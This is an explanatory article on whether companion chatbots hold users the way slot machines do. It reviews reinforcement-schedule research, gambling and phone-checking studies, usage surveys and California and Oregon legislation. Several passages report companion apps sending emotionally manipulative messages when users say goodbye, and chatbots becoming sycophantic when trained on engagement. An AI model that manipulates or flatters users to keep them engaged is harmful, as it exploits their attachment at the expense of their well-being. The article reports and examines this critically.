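# Variable-ratio reinforcement and attachment to companion AI

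## What is being claimed about affectionate replies and reward schedules?

Variable-ratio reinforcement rewards a behaviour after an unpredictable number of repetitions. Slot machines work roughly this way, since most pulls win nothing and the player cannot tell which pull will win next. Some researchers, designers and lawmakers think that chatbots keep people coming back in a similar way when people use them for friendship or romance, with affection as the reward. The idea comes from operant conditioning, a branch of the psychology of learning, and much of the argument over chatbots depends on the exact meanings of its terms.

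### Operant conditioning and its schedules

Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. In the standard demonstration, an experimenter puts a hungry rat in a small box with a lever. Eventually the rat bumps the lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. If the rat then presses the lever more often than before, the pellet is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. A rat that has just eaten its fill may ignore the lever, in which case the same pellet is not a reinforcer. B. F. Skinner, who invented the box, wanted an account built on things an observer could count, so the definition refers only to changes in behaviour and leaves out inner states such as satisfaction.

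If the experimenter then stops the food, the rat keeps pressing for a while, slows down, and eventually mostly stops. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and they use the time it takes as a measure of persistence. A rat that continues for hundreds of unrewarded presses has a more persistent habit than one that stops after twenty.

The experimenter need not reward every press, either. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that decides which responses bring the reinforcer, and Skinner and Charles Ferster described many schedules in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). Five of them are relevant to chatbots.

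| Schedule | Rule | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every response brings the reinforcer | A light switch, where each flick lights the room |
| Fixed-ratio | The reinforcer comes after a set number of responses | A café card that earns a free coffee after every ten |
| Variable-ratio | The reinforcer comes after a number of responses that varies around a fixed average | A video game that drops treasure after anywhere from five to fifteen defeated monsters, ten on average |
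| Random-ratio | Every response has the same fixed chance of bringing the reinforcer | A slot machine |
| Variable-interval | The first response after an unpredictable waiting time brings the reinforcer, and extra responses gain almost nothing | Checking an inbox for a friend's reply |

Every schedule in the table except the continuous one is intermittent, since only some responses pay.

People often say "variable-ratio" when they have slot machines in mind, but slot machines strictly use a random-ratio schedule. If each pull wins with probability p, the average wait is 1/p pulls, and the chance of n losses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When one pull in ten wins, the average wait is ten pulls, but about 4% of waits are longer than thirty, and the chance of winning after thirty losses is still one in ten. In the video game, no wait is longer than fifteen.

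The difference between ratio and interval schedules probably matters more for chatbots. On a ratio schedule, someone who responds twice as fast gets about twice as many rewards. On an interval schedule, responding faster gains almost nothing. Someone who checks their inbox every ten minutes sees a friend's reply at most ten minutes later than someone who watches the screen all day. Both schedules can be unpredictable, so unpredictability alone does not make something comparable to a slot machine.

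The slot-machine claim rests on the textbook finding that variable-ratio schedules produce more persistent behaviour, and slower extinction, than fixed schedules. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which uses the gambling parallel for a different purpose, stresses that this finding is about the structure of the schedule, whatever the reward. This makes it tempting to extend the result from food pellets to coins and then to kind words.

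### Companion AI and the people who use it

Companion AI is any chatbot that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship. Companies built Replika and Character.AI for this. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also become companions when people use them this way, so *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category".

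Lawmakers have faced the same problem of deciding which chatbots count as companions. *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, examines a bill that defined a companion chatbot by its capacities: human-like responses, the ability to meet a user's social needs, and a relationship that carries over from one conversation to the next. Trade groups led by TechNet objected that the definition would cover general-purpose models. The committee's staff replied that it should, and cited a newspaper profile of a woman whose romance with ChatGPT began when she told it to play an inattentive partner.

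According to Scientific American's May 2025 article *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, more than half a billion people have downloaded products such as Xiaoice and Replika. The companies themselves report tens of millions of monthly users, so most downloads evidently do not lead to lasting use.

The best-known survey figures come from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which surveyed American 13- to 17-year-olds in 2025. McLean (2026), in *Written Testimony* to the Oregon legislature, reports that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that 52% use one at least a few times a month. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, cites a lower figure from the same survey, that 33% had used AI for personal interactions such as emotional support, friendship or intimate relationships. Of the three figures, this one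 is closest to companion AI as defined above. Bernstein also cites surveys in which 64% of teens use chatbots and 52% of Americans use AI weekly, but these cover chatbots of every kind, and much of that use is presumably homework, search and office work.

Estimates of how long people spend with their AI companions conflict. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users, described in Scientific American, 42% logged on a few times a week and 15% did so daily. More than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put Character.AI's average at around two hours a day across more than 20 million users. Neither estimate is solid, because the committee took its number from a website that compiles company statistics and the survey relied on volunteers' reports of their own habits. They may also describe different people, since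 the committee's figure covers a single popular app and the survey covers a mixture.

### What companies measure, and how a reward model uses it

Companies track use with engagement metrics. Session length is the time from opening the app to leaving it. Return rate is how often a user comes back, such as the number of days per week they open the app. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set number of days. If 1,000 people install an app and 200 of them are active thirty days later, its thirty-day retention is 20%. A user can be high on one metric and low on another, as when someone opens an app every morning but only for three minutes.

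Whether a company cares more about keeping subscribers or about how long people use the app depends partly on how it earns money. Some companion apps charge $10 to $20 a month and keep relationship types such as "partner" behind the paywall, so they benefit when people stay subscribed. Bernstein argues that companies are increasingly turning to advertising, the social media model, which makes each extra minute of use valuable too.

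Researchers also use engagement metrics. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) covers a working paper that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School co-wrote on how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Many replied with emotionally manipulative messages. Users then stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words, and in some cases engagement after the goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. These figures cover only the end of one conversation, so they don't show whether users came back later.

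Measurements of this kind can feed back into the chatbot through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict some human signal. To predict which of two replies people prefer, for example, developers show people many pairs, record their choices, and adjust the reward model until it tends to give the preferred reply the higher score. In a common version, the predicted chance that a person picks reply A over reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance. Developers can then generate several draft replies and send the one with the top score, or train the chatbot itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the reward model instead predicts whether the user will write again, the same methods shift the chatbot towards replies that keep people writing. The California Assembly Committee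 on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, to training that puts pleasant short-term interactions ahead of long-term well-being. This kind of "reward" is easily confused with a reinforcer in Skinner's sense, which would have to shape the person, but the score shapes the software and the user never sees it.

### Who makes the slot-machine comparison

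Yu-kai Chou, who designs and writes about gamification (the use of game mechanics in other products), says that streaks, paywalled affection and guilt-laden goodbyes hold users "the way slot machines keep players seated". But chance plays little part in streaks or paywalls, since a streak falls due every day and a paywall has a listed price. Chou's comparison therefore seems to be more about keeping people engaged than about the schedule of payouts.

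Others do point to chance, in either the timing or the content of replies. A Scientific American article describes apps that insert a random delay before a reply, and links this to the inconsistent reward that keeps people hooked. In a 2025 conference paper on the "dark addiction patterns" of chatbots, Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon identify four patterns. The first is non-deterministic responses, meaning that the same message can bring a different answer each time. The other three are the immediate display of replies, notifications, and an empathetic, agreeable manner.

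In CP24's *It's just been my best friend* (2026), Shen also said that instant feedback is one feature that sets chatbots apart from other technology addictions, because a chatbot will always answer, while people on social media may not. By this description, the reply is certain and only its wording varies, which fits poorly with the slot machine comparison.

Legislators have gone furthest in adopting the laboratory's vocabulary. In the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025), staff summarised the July 2025 draft of the state's bill as a bar on rewards given on a "variable reinforcement schedule". The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* also mentions a variable schedule. The privacy committee's example of an unpredictable reward was an unsolicited "I miss you" message. This example adds a third place to look for chance, which is whether a message arrives at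 all.

Some of the most worried critics raise a serious concern that does not depend on chatbots giving affection unpredictably. McLean, who testified on behalf of more than 1,000 mental health professionals who had signed an open letter asking for safeguards for minors, objects that AI companions are always available and answer at once. She argues that children learn from the lapses and repairs that occur when caregivers get distracted, miss cues and come back, and that a child who leans on an AI companion gets no such practice. McLean calls this a shift from capturing attention to capturing attachment.

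### Five claims in one

"Companion chatbots hook people as slot machines do" bundles together several statements that could be true or false separately. Suppose it turned out that chatbots answer every message warmly. People might still come to depend on them, but the slot machine would be the wrong model, and a law against variable rewards would miss the cause. The statements are these:

1. Affectionate replies act as reinforcers. It is not enough that people enjoy them. Warmth has to make people write or return more than they otherwise would, so the test is to change how warm the replies are, leave their usefulness alone, and see whether behaviour changes.

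2. Affectionate replies arrive on a variable-ratio schedule. Someone with chat logs could count the user's messages between one affectionate reply and the next. If the count is always one, the schedule is continuous. If affection depends on how much time has passed, and hardly at all on how much the user writes, it is closer to an interval schedule.

3. That schedule makes use persistent. Here the comparison is between people who get affection unpredictably and people who get it reliably, and the telling moment is when the affection stops. High retention cannot settle the matter by itself, because users who keep coming back are usually still getting replies.

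4. The persistence is what people call attachment. Psychologists recognise attachment by other signs than repetition, among them turning to a particular figure in distress and suffering when separated from it. A gambler can feed a machine for hours and happily switch to the one beside it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies that keeps meaningful connection, true attachment and behavioural addiction apart, and evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

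5. Training on engagement creates the schedule or sharpens it. To check this, one would compare the same chatbot before and after developers train it on a metric such as session length, and look at how its affection is spread across replies. A rise in the metric would not be enough. Training might lengthen sessions by making every single reply warmer, and that would push the chatbot towards continuous reinforcement and away from the slot machine.

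## What do variable-ratio schedules do to behaviour in the laboratory?

The textbook finding behind the slot-machine comparison combines two separate results from experiments with pigeons and rats. Animals on variable-ratio schedules respond fast while the food keeps coming. Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time also often lasts longer after the food stops than behaviour that was rewarded every time. Psychologists explain the two results differently and still argue about both, so a chatbot could produce one without the other.

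### Ferster and Skinner's pigeons

Skinner began using intermittent schedules because he was running out of food pellets, which he made himself. One Saturday afternoon around 1930, he asked why he had to reward every lever press. The large-scale work came two decades later, when Ferster and Skinner recorded about a quarter of a billion responses over more than 70,000 hours for *Schedules of Reinforcement*. The responses were mostly from pigeons pecking a small disc, called a key, that worked a food dispenser. Each peck moved a pen one step across a roll of moving paper, so fast pecking drew a steep line. Ferster and Skinner judged the effects by looking at the lines and used no statistics.

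On the variable-ratio schedule VR 360, a pigeon gets food after an average of 360 pecks. Ferster and Skinner took the number of pecks required each time from a shuffled list of numbers between 1 and 720. After six sessions, one bird was pecking about one and a half times a second, and another two to two and a half times. One of them later kept up about seven pecks a second for long stretches, then stopped for over an hour in the next session. The other never settled into sustained pecking and worked in bursts, with pauses of 10 to 70 seconds between them. The steady, rapid pecking that textbooks describe is clearer on VR 110, where birds pecked about four times a second after Ferster and Skinner had raised the ratio gradually.

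Experimenters had to raise the average number of pecks required for food gradually. A bird that went straight from food for every peck to a large ratio would stop pecking, and any bird stops if the average gets high enough.

Comparing a variable ratio with a fixed ratio that has the same average shows what unpredictability adds. Ferster and Skinner did this by switching a bird from VR 360 to FR 360, where food came after exactly 360 pecks. By the third session the bird was pausing after most feedings, and the pauses grew. In the last 70 minutes it made only 250 pecks, too few to earn a single feeding. When they switched back to the variable ratio, the long pauses went away. A likely reason is that a bird that has just eaten is always 360 pecks from its next meal on the fixed ratio, but might be only one peck away on the variable ratio. This is probably the best support in the book for the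 slot-machine comparison, since the average number of pecks per feeding stayed the same and only the predictability changed. But it comes from very few birds, at a ratio close to the highest they would tolerate.

Unpredictable rewards may also affect how animals later respond to other rewards. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* describes experiments in which Mascia and colleagues had rats work for saccharin on either variable-ratio or fixed-ratio schedules. Later the rats could press for amphetamine, with each dose requiring more presses than the last. The rats trained on variable-ratio schedules took the drug at a higher rate than those trained on fixed-ratio schedules.

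### Same food, faster pecking

Most of the other evidence compares variable-ratio schedules with variable-interval ones. A bird that pecks faster on a ratio schedule also eats more often, so the extra food alone might explain its speed. To check this, Ferster and Skinner linked the boxes of two birds in separate rooms, a method called yoking. They trained both birds on a variable-interval schedule with an average wait of five minutes, then moved the lead bird to a variable ratio. Each time the lead bird earned food, the equipment made food available for its partner's next peck. The partner therefore stayed on an interval schedule but could eat as often as the lead bird, and at nearly the same moments.

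This experiment used only two pairs of birds. In one pair, by the fourth session, the ratio bird was pecking two to three times a second and its partner slightly less than once. By the 29th session, the ratio bird was pecking in runs of about 75 at three a second, with pauses of one to two minutes between runs. Its overall rate was therefore between 0.5 and 0.9 pecks a second, hardly different from its partner's rate of up to about 0.75. In the other pair, the experiment failed. The ratio bird slowed down and then reached a requirement of 1,980 pecks, which it did not complete in the remaining four hours of the session.

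Later work strengthened the evidence for this result. In *Yoked variable-ratio and variable-interval responding in pigeons*, Catania, Matthews and colleagues (1977) yoked one group of pairs as Ferster and Skinner had. In another group, the interval bird led, and the ratio bird had to make as many pecks for each feeding as the interval bird had made. The ratio bird pecked faster within two sessions in more than three-quarters of the pairs, and within four sessions in all of them.

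Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, reports data from four pigeons that each worked on a ratio schedule and an interval schedule in turn, with the waits from the ratio schedule reused in the interval schedule. The pigeons pecked clearly faster on the ratio schedule when food came at moderate rates, but the difference nearly disappeared when food came very often.

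Both birds in a yoked pair face unpredictable waits for the same food, so unpredictability cannot explain why the ratio bird pecks faster.

### What an extra response gains

One explanation starts from what the animal gets for working harder. A feedback function is an equation that gives the rate of reward, R, for each rate of responding, B. On a variable ratio that averages n responses per reward, it is a straight line:

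R = B/n

On a variable interval, a reward becomes ready after an average wait of t. The animal must then respond to collect it, which takes another 1/B on average if responses come at random moments. The typical time between rewards is therefore t + 1/B, and the rate is

R = 1/(t + 1/B)

*Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec, 1982) treats ratio and interval schedules as one family, in which each reward requires an amount of time, t, and a number of responses, n. In the notation used here, 1/R = t + n/B. A pure ratio schedule has t = 0, and a simple interval schedule has n = 1.

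The interval equation is an approximation, but apparently a very good one. Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions*, simulated responding at every whole-number rate up to 200 responses a minute, with 500 one-hour sessions at each rate. On a 30-second schedule, the equation accounted for 99.7% of the variation in reward rate, compared with between 68% and 90% for three alternatives. The simulated animal never changed its behaviour in response to reward, so the study tests how well the equation describes the schedule, not how real animals respond to it.

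Suppose an animal triples its response rate, from 20 a minute to 60. On VR 10, its rewards also triple, from 2 a minute to 6. On a variable-interval schedule of 30 seconds, they rise from 1/(0.5 + 1/20) = 1.82 a minute to 1/(0.5 + 1/60) = 1.94, a gain of about 6%. Each extra response on the interval schedule also adds less as the animal speeds up. Gaining one more reward takes about 120 extra responses at 20 a minute and about 960 at 60 a minute, while on VR 10 it takes ten on average at either rate.

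Baum offers a theory of why ratio schedules produce such high response rates and why responding can also collapse. In Baum's model, getting food makes a bird peck more. When a ratio schedule requires few pecks for each food delivery, the extra pecking brings more food, which leads to still more pecking, until the bird reaches a physical limit or other activities take up its time. When the schedule requires many pecks, a bird that slows a little gets less food, so it slows further and eventually stops. This doesn't happen on an interval schedule, because a bird that slows down loses very little food.

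With the settings Baum chose, the model predicts that a bird will keep pecking on VR 320 but not on VR 640, and that it will keep up some pecking on an interval schedule with an average wait of 16 minutes. Real pigeons behave roughly this way. In data that Baum reviews, variable-ratio schedules stopped sustaining pecking when food came less than about 0.4 times a minute, while interval schedules sustained it at far lower rates of food. So when rewards continue but grow rare, pecking breaks down sooner on variable-ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even though variable-ratio schedules are sometimes called the most persistent kind.

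### The rival account, in terms of pauses

Other psychologists doubt that animals track anything as broad as the relation between overall effort and overall reward, and look instead at the pause just before each response. On a random interval of 30 seconds, the longer an animal has waited since its last response, the more likely it is that a reward has become available. A response is rewarded about 3% of the time after a one-second pause, 28% after ten seconds and 63% after thirty. Interval schedules therefore reward waiting. Ratio schedules don't, because the chance of reward is the same after any pause (10% on a random ratio of 10).

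Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, tested this with 36 rats in three groups of twelve. One group pressed a lever on a random-ratio schedule that delivered food for one press in twenty on average. A second group got food at about the same rate on an interval schedule in which a computer used the rat's last 50 pauses to set the chance that the next press would produce food. The chance was set so that food would keep arriving at the planned rate if the rat kept up its recent pace. One long pause therefore barely changed the chance of food. These rats pressed about as fast as the ratio rats, with no detectable difference at the end of the first phase.

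In the second phase, the remaining group worked on an ordinary interval schedule, again with matched food, and pressed more slowly than the other two. Removing the reward for waiting therefore seems to have been enough to close the gap, at least for lever-pressing rats. But the difference between the two interval groups was modest (p = 0.03), and an earlier experiment with chain-pulling rats found that a gap remained.

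Two more experiments support the same conclusion. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* describes one with pigeons on two-part schedules. In the first version, a wait came before a short ratio requirement, so extra pecking brought little more reward overall, and a long pause before the final peck brought none. In the second, the ratio came before the wait, so extra pecking brought more reward overall, but so did a pause at the end. If feedback functions controlled response rate, the pigeons would have pecked faster in the second version, but they pecked faster in the first, where the schedule ended in a ratio. An abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reports a similar result in rats. They responded faster on a variable ratio than on a special interval schedule with an equivalent feedback function, and the pauses that led to reward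 were shorter on the ratio.

Baum objects that the pause account does not explain the very high response rates on ratio schedules, and that it predicts far slower responding on interval schedules than animals actually show. This is a fair objection to the account as a complete theory, but experiments that separate the pause and feedback accounts have mostly favoured the pause account. The feedback account better explains why pecking collapses when a ratio gets too large, which the pause account was not really meant to explain.

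### Why occasional reward can slow extinction

Most of the worry about slot machines concerns what happens when the rewards stop. In the partial-reinforcement extinction effect, behaviour usually lasts longer after rewards stop (extinction) if it was previously rewarded only some of the time. Lloyd Humphreys drew attention to the effect in 1939 with experiments on conditioned eyeblinks in people. Researchers soon found it in animals that had to do something for food. Hilton (1967) called it easy to replicate in that setting but extremely difficult to get reliably from animals in classical conditioning, where a signal comes before food or a shock and the animal need not do anything. According to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*, most tests of the effect have used animals.

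The simplest explanation is that an animal used to failures takes longer to notice that anything has changed. If each response is independently rewarded with probability p, k failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ᵏ. An animal that suspects a change once the probability of a run of failures drops below 1% would need 44 failures when p = 0.1, 7 when p = 0.5, 2 when p = 0.95, and only 1 when every response had been rewarded.

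For the slot-machine comparison, this means that a little unreliability adds very little persistence, since rewarding 95% of responses is almost the same as rewarding all of them. Persistence also depends on whether the animal can predict the gaps between rewards. An animal on a fixed ratio of ten can tell that the rule has changed after ten unrewarded responses in a row, but on a random ratio with the same average it needs 44 to be fairly sure.

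*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives the modern version of this discrimination account. If an animal sorts its experience into situations, then occasional unreinforced trials during training give it less reason to treat extinction as a new situation.

Abram Amsel's frustration theory explains persistence through emotion. A rat that expects food at the end of a runway and finds none becomes frustrated, and it soon starts to feel some of that frustration on the way there. If food sometimes turns up anyway, the rat is rewarded for running while frustrated, so frustration becomes a cue to keep going. A rat that has always found food has never learned to run while frustrated, so it falters when extinction first frustrates it.

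E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory explains the same persistence through memory. The rat remembers how the last few trials turned out, and if food has often followed three unrewarded trials, the memory of three unrewarded trials becomes a sign that food is coming. The order of rewarded and unrewarded trials should therefore matter as well as their proportion, because an unrewarded trial increases persistence only if a rewarded one follows it. *Avian Emotions* uses the spacing of trials to distinguish these explanations. When trials are seconds or minutes apart, leftover traces of the previous trial could produce the effect without any emotion, so evidence of frustration requires trials spaced further apart.

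Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon doubted that the animal had become more persistent. In their timing account, animals estimate how often reward comes and give up once they have missed too many expected rewards. A rat that quits after missing six expected rewards will quit after six trials if every trial used to be rewarded, and after twelve if half of them were. It lasts longer in the second case without tolerating any more missed rewards. *Affective–associative two-process theory* also describes the effect in terms of the number of expected reinforcers omitted during extinction.

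### When the effect fails

Researchers have recently tested these theories against each other, and some experiments have failed to find the effect. In four experiments, Chan and Harris (2019, *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*) found that the proportion of rewarded trials during training predicts how many trials extinction takes. This fits the idea that animals count missed rewards, but it leaves open whether they learn about trials or about time.

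Experimenters can separate the effect of unrewarded trials from that of a lower reward rate by keeping the rate equal. For example, a 24-second signal that always ends in food and a 12-second signal that ends in food half the time both give one feeding per 24 seconds of signal. If animals track only that rate, extinction should take equally long for both. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb concluded in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* (2019) that extinction is slower after partial reinforcement because animals learn about the unrewarded trials, not because the rate is lower. But *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025) reports two mouse experiments that controlled the rate and found no such effect. An earlier mouse study had reported one, but its groups were responding at different levels before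 extinction began, which makes their speeds of extinction hard to compare.

Animals probably learn both what to expect on each trial and how long to expect to wait for a reward. *Information, certainty, and learning* (2026) reports that rats' response rates rose almost in proportion to the rate of reward, with one line accounting for 81% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a thesis from the University of Sydney, describes an experiment in which the effect still appeared when food came much less often than before but never stopped completely. The thesis concludes that animals learn both things, which is a problem for theories that rely on only one.

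Memory also affects persistence, sometimes by reducing it. Jiao and Harris (2024), in *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, found that an animal's knowledge of the order of trials can weaken the effect. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) found that it also weakens when time passes between training and extinction. Perhaps the animal's memory of earlier failures fades, making new failures more surprising.

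Intermittent reinforcement may not make a learned response last longer when the reinforcer is a shock instead of food. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* describes groups of mice that got a mild shock after every tone, after half of the tones, or after one tone in ten. The groups differed in how they learned to fear the tone, but their fear faded in much the same way once the shocks stopped.

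The effect of partial reward also depends on the study's design. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* points out that most early demonstrations compared a group given continuous reward with a separate group given partial reward. In most laboratory studies where the same individual experienced both, partial reward made performance worse. It also did so in most field studies of workers, including one in which tree planters got less done when their bonuses were uncertain. The field results mostly concern how hard people work while they are still being paid, so they don't directly contradict a finding about extinction. They do count against the more popular idea that unpredictable rewards always make people work harder.

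### Rich rewards and behavioural momentum

John Nevin's work raises a more basic problem for the slot-machine comparison, because it suggests that frequent reward can make behaviour harder to disrupt. Nevin compared behaviour to a moving object, with the rate of responding as its speed and the rate of reward in that setting as its mass. The greater the mass, the harder the object is to stop. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that, on this account, an animal given free food on top of what it earns should work more slowly, because its work now matters less. But its behaviour should also be harder to disrupt, because the setting now provides more reward overall. If affection works like food, an unsolicited "I miss you" from a chatbot might count as free food.

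*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives an equation for clinicians. For plain extinction, with no other source of reward, it reduces to

Bₛ/B₀ = 10^(−s(c + dr)/√r)

where B₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, Bₛ is the rate after s sessions without reward, and r is the number of rewards an hour beforehand. The constant c is the disruption that comes from cutting the link between response and reward, and d scales the disruption from the change in surroundings when the rewards disappear. Take c = 1 and d = 0.001 for illustration. After five sessions of extinction, behaviour that used to earn 30 rewards an hour has fallen to about 11% of its old rate. Behaviour that earned 120 an hour is still at 31%.

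The same equation allows for the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. Persistence rises with the rate of reward only up to c/d, or 1,000 rewards an hour with these constants. Above that, the end of the rewards is so obvious that persistence falls. So the two findings needn't contradict each other. But how persistent an animal looks also depends on whether we count its responses after the rewards stop or compare them with its earlier rate, as Nevin did.

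There is some evidence for momentum in people. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (2025) describes experiments in which volunteers first responded with a computer mouse and then had to use a stiff spring-loaded button. Their responding generally, though not always, held up better where rewards had come more often. Larger rewards made no consistent difference.

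Clinicians have also based treatments on the theory. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, analysed 24 data sets from the treatment of severe destructive behaviour, such as a child hitting people to get attention. One strategy was to reward the unwanted behaviour less often before treatment, in the hope that less of it would return later. The partial-reinforcement extinction effect alone would predict that more of it would return.

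Steady warmth from a companion AI is not necessarily safer than unpredictable warmth. If affectionate replies are reinforcers and momentum theory holds for them, a chatbot that is affectionate many times an hour could build a habit that is harder to break than the habit built by a chatbot that is affectionate less often.

### What the experiments count

All these results are about how fast animals respond or how long they keep responding, and even the rates are easy to misread. Baum notes that pigeons on interval schedules peck the key by moving their heads back and forth, while pigeons on ratio schedules tend to flick or nibble at it. Each flick takes less time than a peck but counts the same. In Baum's model, a ratio bird could make 200 key contacts in the time an interval bird needs for 100. The curves for the two schedules would match if they showed time spent at the key instead of the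 number of contacts.

A pigeon on a variable-ratio schedule that pecks twice as fast as another may not spend any more time at the key, and its pecking rate does not show whether it likes the key. An extinction test adds only how long the bird keeps pecking after the food stops. People often follow schedules less closely than pigeons do, so they may not respond to a chatbot's affectionate messages in the same way. If they did, they would send more messages and take longer to stop when the affection ended. Finding out whether they had also grown fond of the chatbot would require a different kind of measurement.

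## Does unpredictable reward explain compulsive checking in people?

People gamble, post and check their phones for rewards they cannot predict, and likes, at least, affect how quickly they post. But testing the slot-machine claim requires changing only how predictable a reward is while keeping the reward much the same, and very few experiments do this. The clearest of them use small cash prizes. Experiments with uncertain affection are even rarer, and their results conflict.

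### Gambling machines

A gambling machine picks each result with a random-number generator, so it runs a random-ratio schedule. Haw, in *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement*, placed 856 bets on a real machine, which paid out once every 2.56 presses on average. After a payout, the next press paid again more than 35% of the time, compared with 25% on a variable-ratio schedule with nearly the same average. Random-ratio schedules therefore give more quick wins, balanced by longer losing runs.

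Haw suspects that players notice the quick wins and the losing runs more than the average. Players can change both by paying to bet on more lines at once. When Haw went from 10 lines to 20, payouts became more frequent, from one in every 3.00 presses to one in every 2.20, and the longest losing run fell from twelve presses to seven. Players who bet on more lines lose money faster, even though they win more often.

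It is much less clear whether the schedule itself keeps people playing. Haw found only one published comparison of variable-ratio and random-ratio gambling, a 1980 experiment in which 20 students bet pretend money. They showed no preference between the two and bet similar amounts on each, but the experiment could only have detected a very large effect. Both schedules were unpredictable, so even a clear result would not have shown the effect of unpredictability.

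The partial-reinforcement extinction effect could also explain compulsive checking. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding once rewards end. Years of gambling might have caused this, but people who are slow to give up might also be more likely to become frequent gamblers. The paper also notes that evidence for the role of partial reinforcement in gambling is sparse.

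In one gambling simulation that used ratio schedules, people who started with a large loss later responded faster than people who started with a large win, contrary to the popular idea that an early win hooks people. Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, also found that players were more likely to continue after a loss than after a win. They gave 990 people who had played online slots a £5 bonus, which participants could keep or bet at 30p a spin. Everyone who played got the same sequence of results, which would use up the money after 100 spins. A quarter never played, the average was 18 spins, and ten people played all 100.

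This does not fit well with the simple view that each win strengthens the habit of betting. But someone who has just won also has a good reason to cash out, and the experiment left out people with the most serious gambling problems. Newall and colleagues also describe an analysis of more than 40,000 online gamblers, in which eight features of the games explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made.

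Slot machines also produce near misses, such as two cherries and a lemon. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses might reinforce betting because they look like wins. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) reviewed the research in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* and found the evidence weaker than commonly believed. In one much-cited experiment, Kassinove and Schare had people play a simulated machine on which near misses came up 15%, 30% or 45% of the time. They then removed both the wins and the near misses, and the three groups made an average of about 6, 10 and 7 more plays. Individual players varied widely around these averages, and three similar experiments by other researchers did not produce the same pattern.

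Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, found that people played longer after the wins stopped if near misses continued. But earlier in that game, a win had followed a near miss 75% of the time, so players had good reason to treat near misses as a promising sign, whereas near misses on real slot machines don't predict wins.

Pisklak and colleagues ran their own test with pigeons and then with 178 students. They first rewarded one response in five at random. Then they replaced every win with either a near miss, where the first two symbols matched the winning pattern, or a "far miss", where the last two did. Neither the pigeons nor the students kept responding reliably longer with near misses. Unlike a casino game, though, the students' game favored the player until the wins stopped. Each play cost 5 cents and had a one-in-five chance of paying 40, for an average gain of 3 cents.

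Near misses seem to affect how people feel and how they place the next bet. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) reports online experiments in which near misses made people more motivated to continue, sped up their play and led them to bet more on the next spin. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* describes a scratch-card experiment by Stange and Dixon (2020) in which near misses raised the urge to gamble but did not change how often people bought more cards. So a feature of the game can make people want to gamble more without making them gamble for longer.

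### Checking a phone

Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues (2011), in *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive*, gave the name "checking habit" to brief, repeated looks at changing content that is quick to reach. According to HealthDay's *Smartphones Really Are Habit-Forming*, a typical check lasted less than 30 seconds, and most phone use consisted of these checks. Particular situations triggered them. For example, people read email on a commute or looked at the news when bored. Users called the habit overuse and an annoyance, but not an addiction.

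This tells us when people check. It doesn't tell us whether they would check less if their messages arrived on a timetable.

Like the inbox described earlier, checking for messages is closer to a variable-interval schedule than to a slot machine's variable-ratio schedule. If messages arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and someone checks once every T minutes, the chance that a check finds something new is 1 − e^(−λT). Suppose three messages arrive an hour, however often someone checks. Someone who checks every five minutes finds something on 22% of checks, and someone who checks every minute finds something on 5%. The second person checks five times as often but has only about 10% more successful checks.

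Pigeons on interval schedules keep responding even when food is rare, which fits someone who checks a mostly empty inbox a few times an hour for years. This persistence doesn't explain why anyone would check every minute, unless checking takes so little effort that even a tiny gain is worth it.

Interval schedules may also build habits more easily. In 1983 Anthony Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less afterwards, while rats trained on an interval schedule kept pressing about as much as before.

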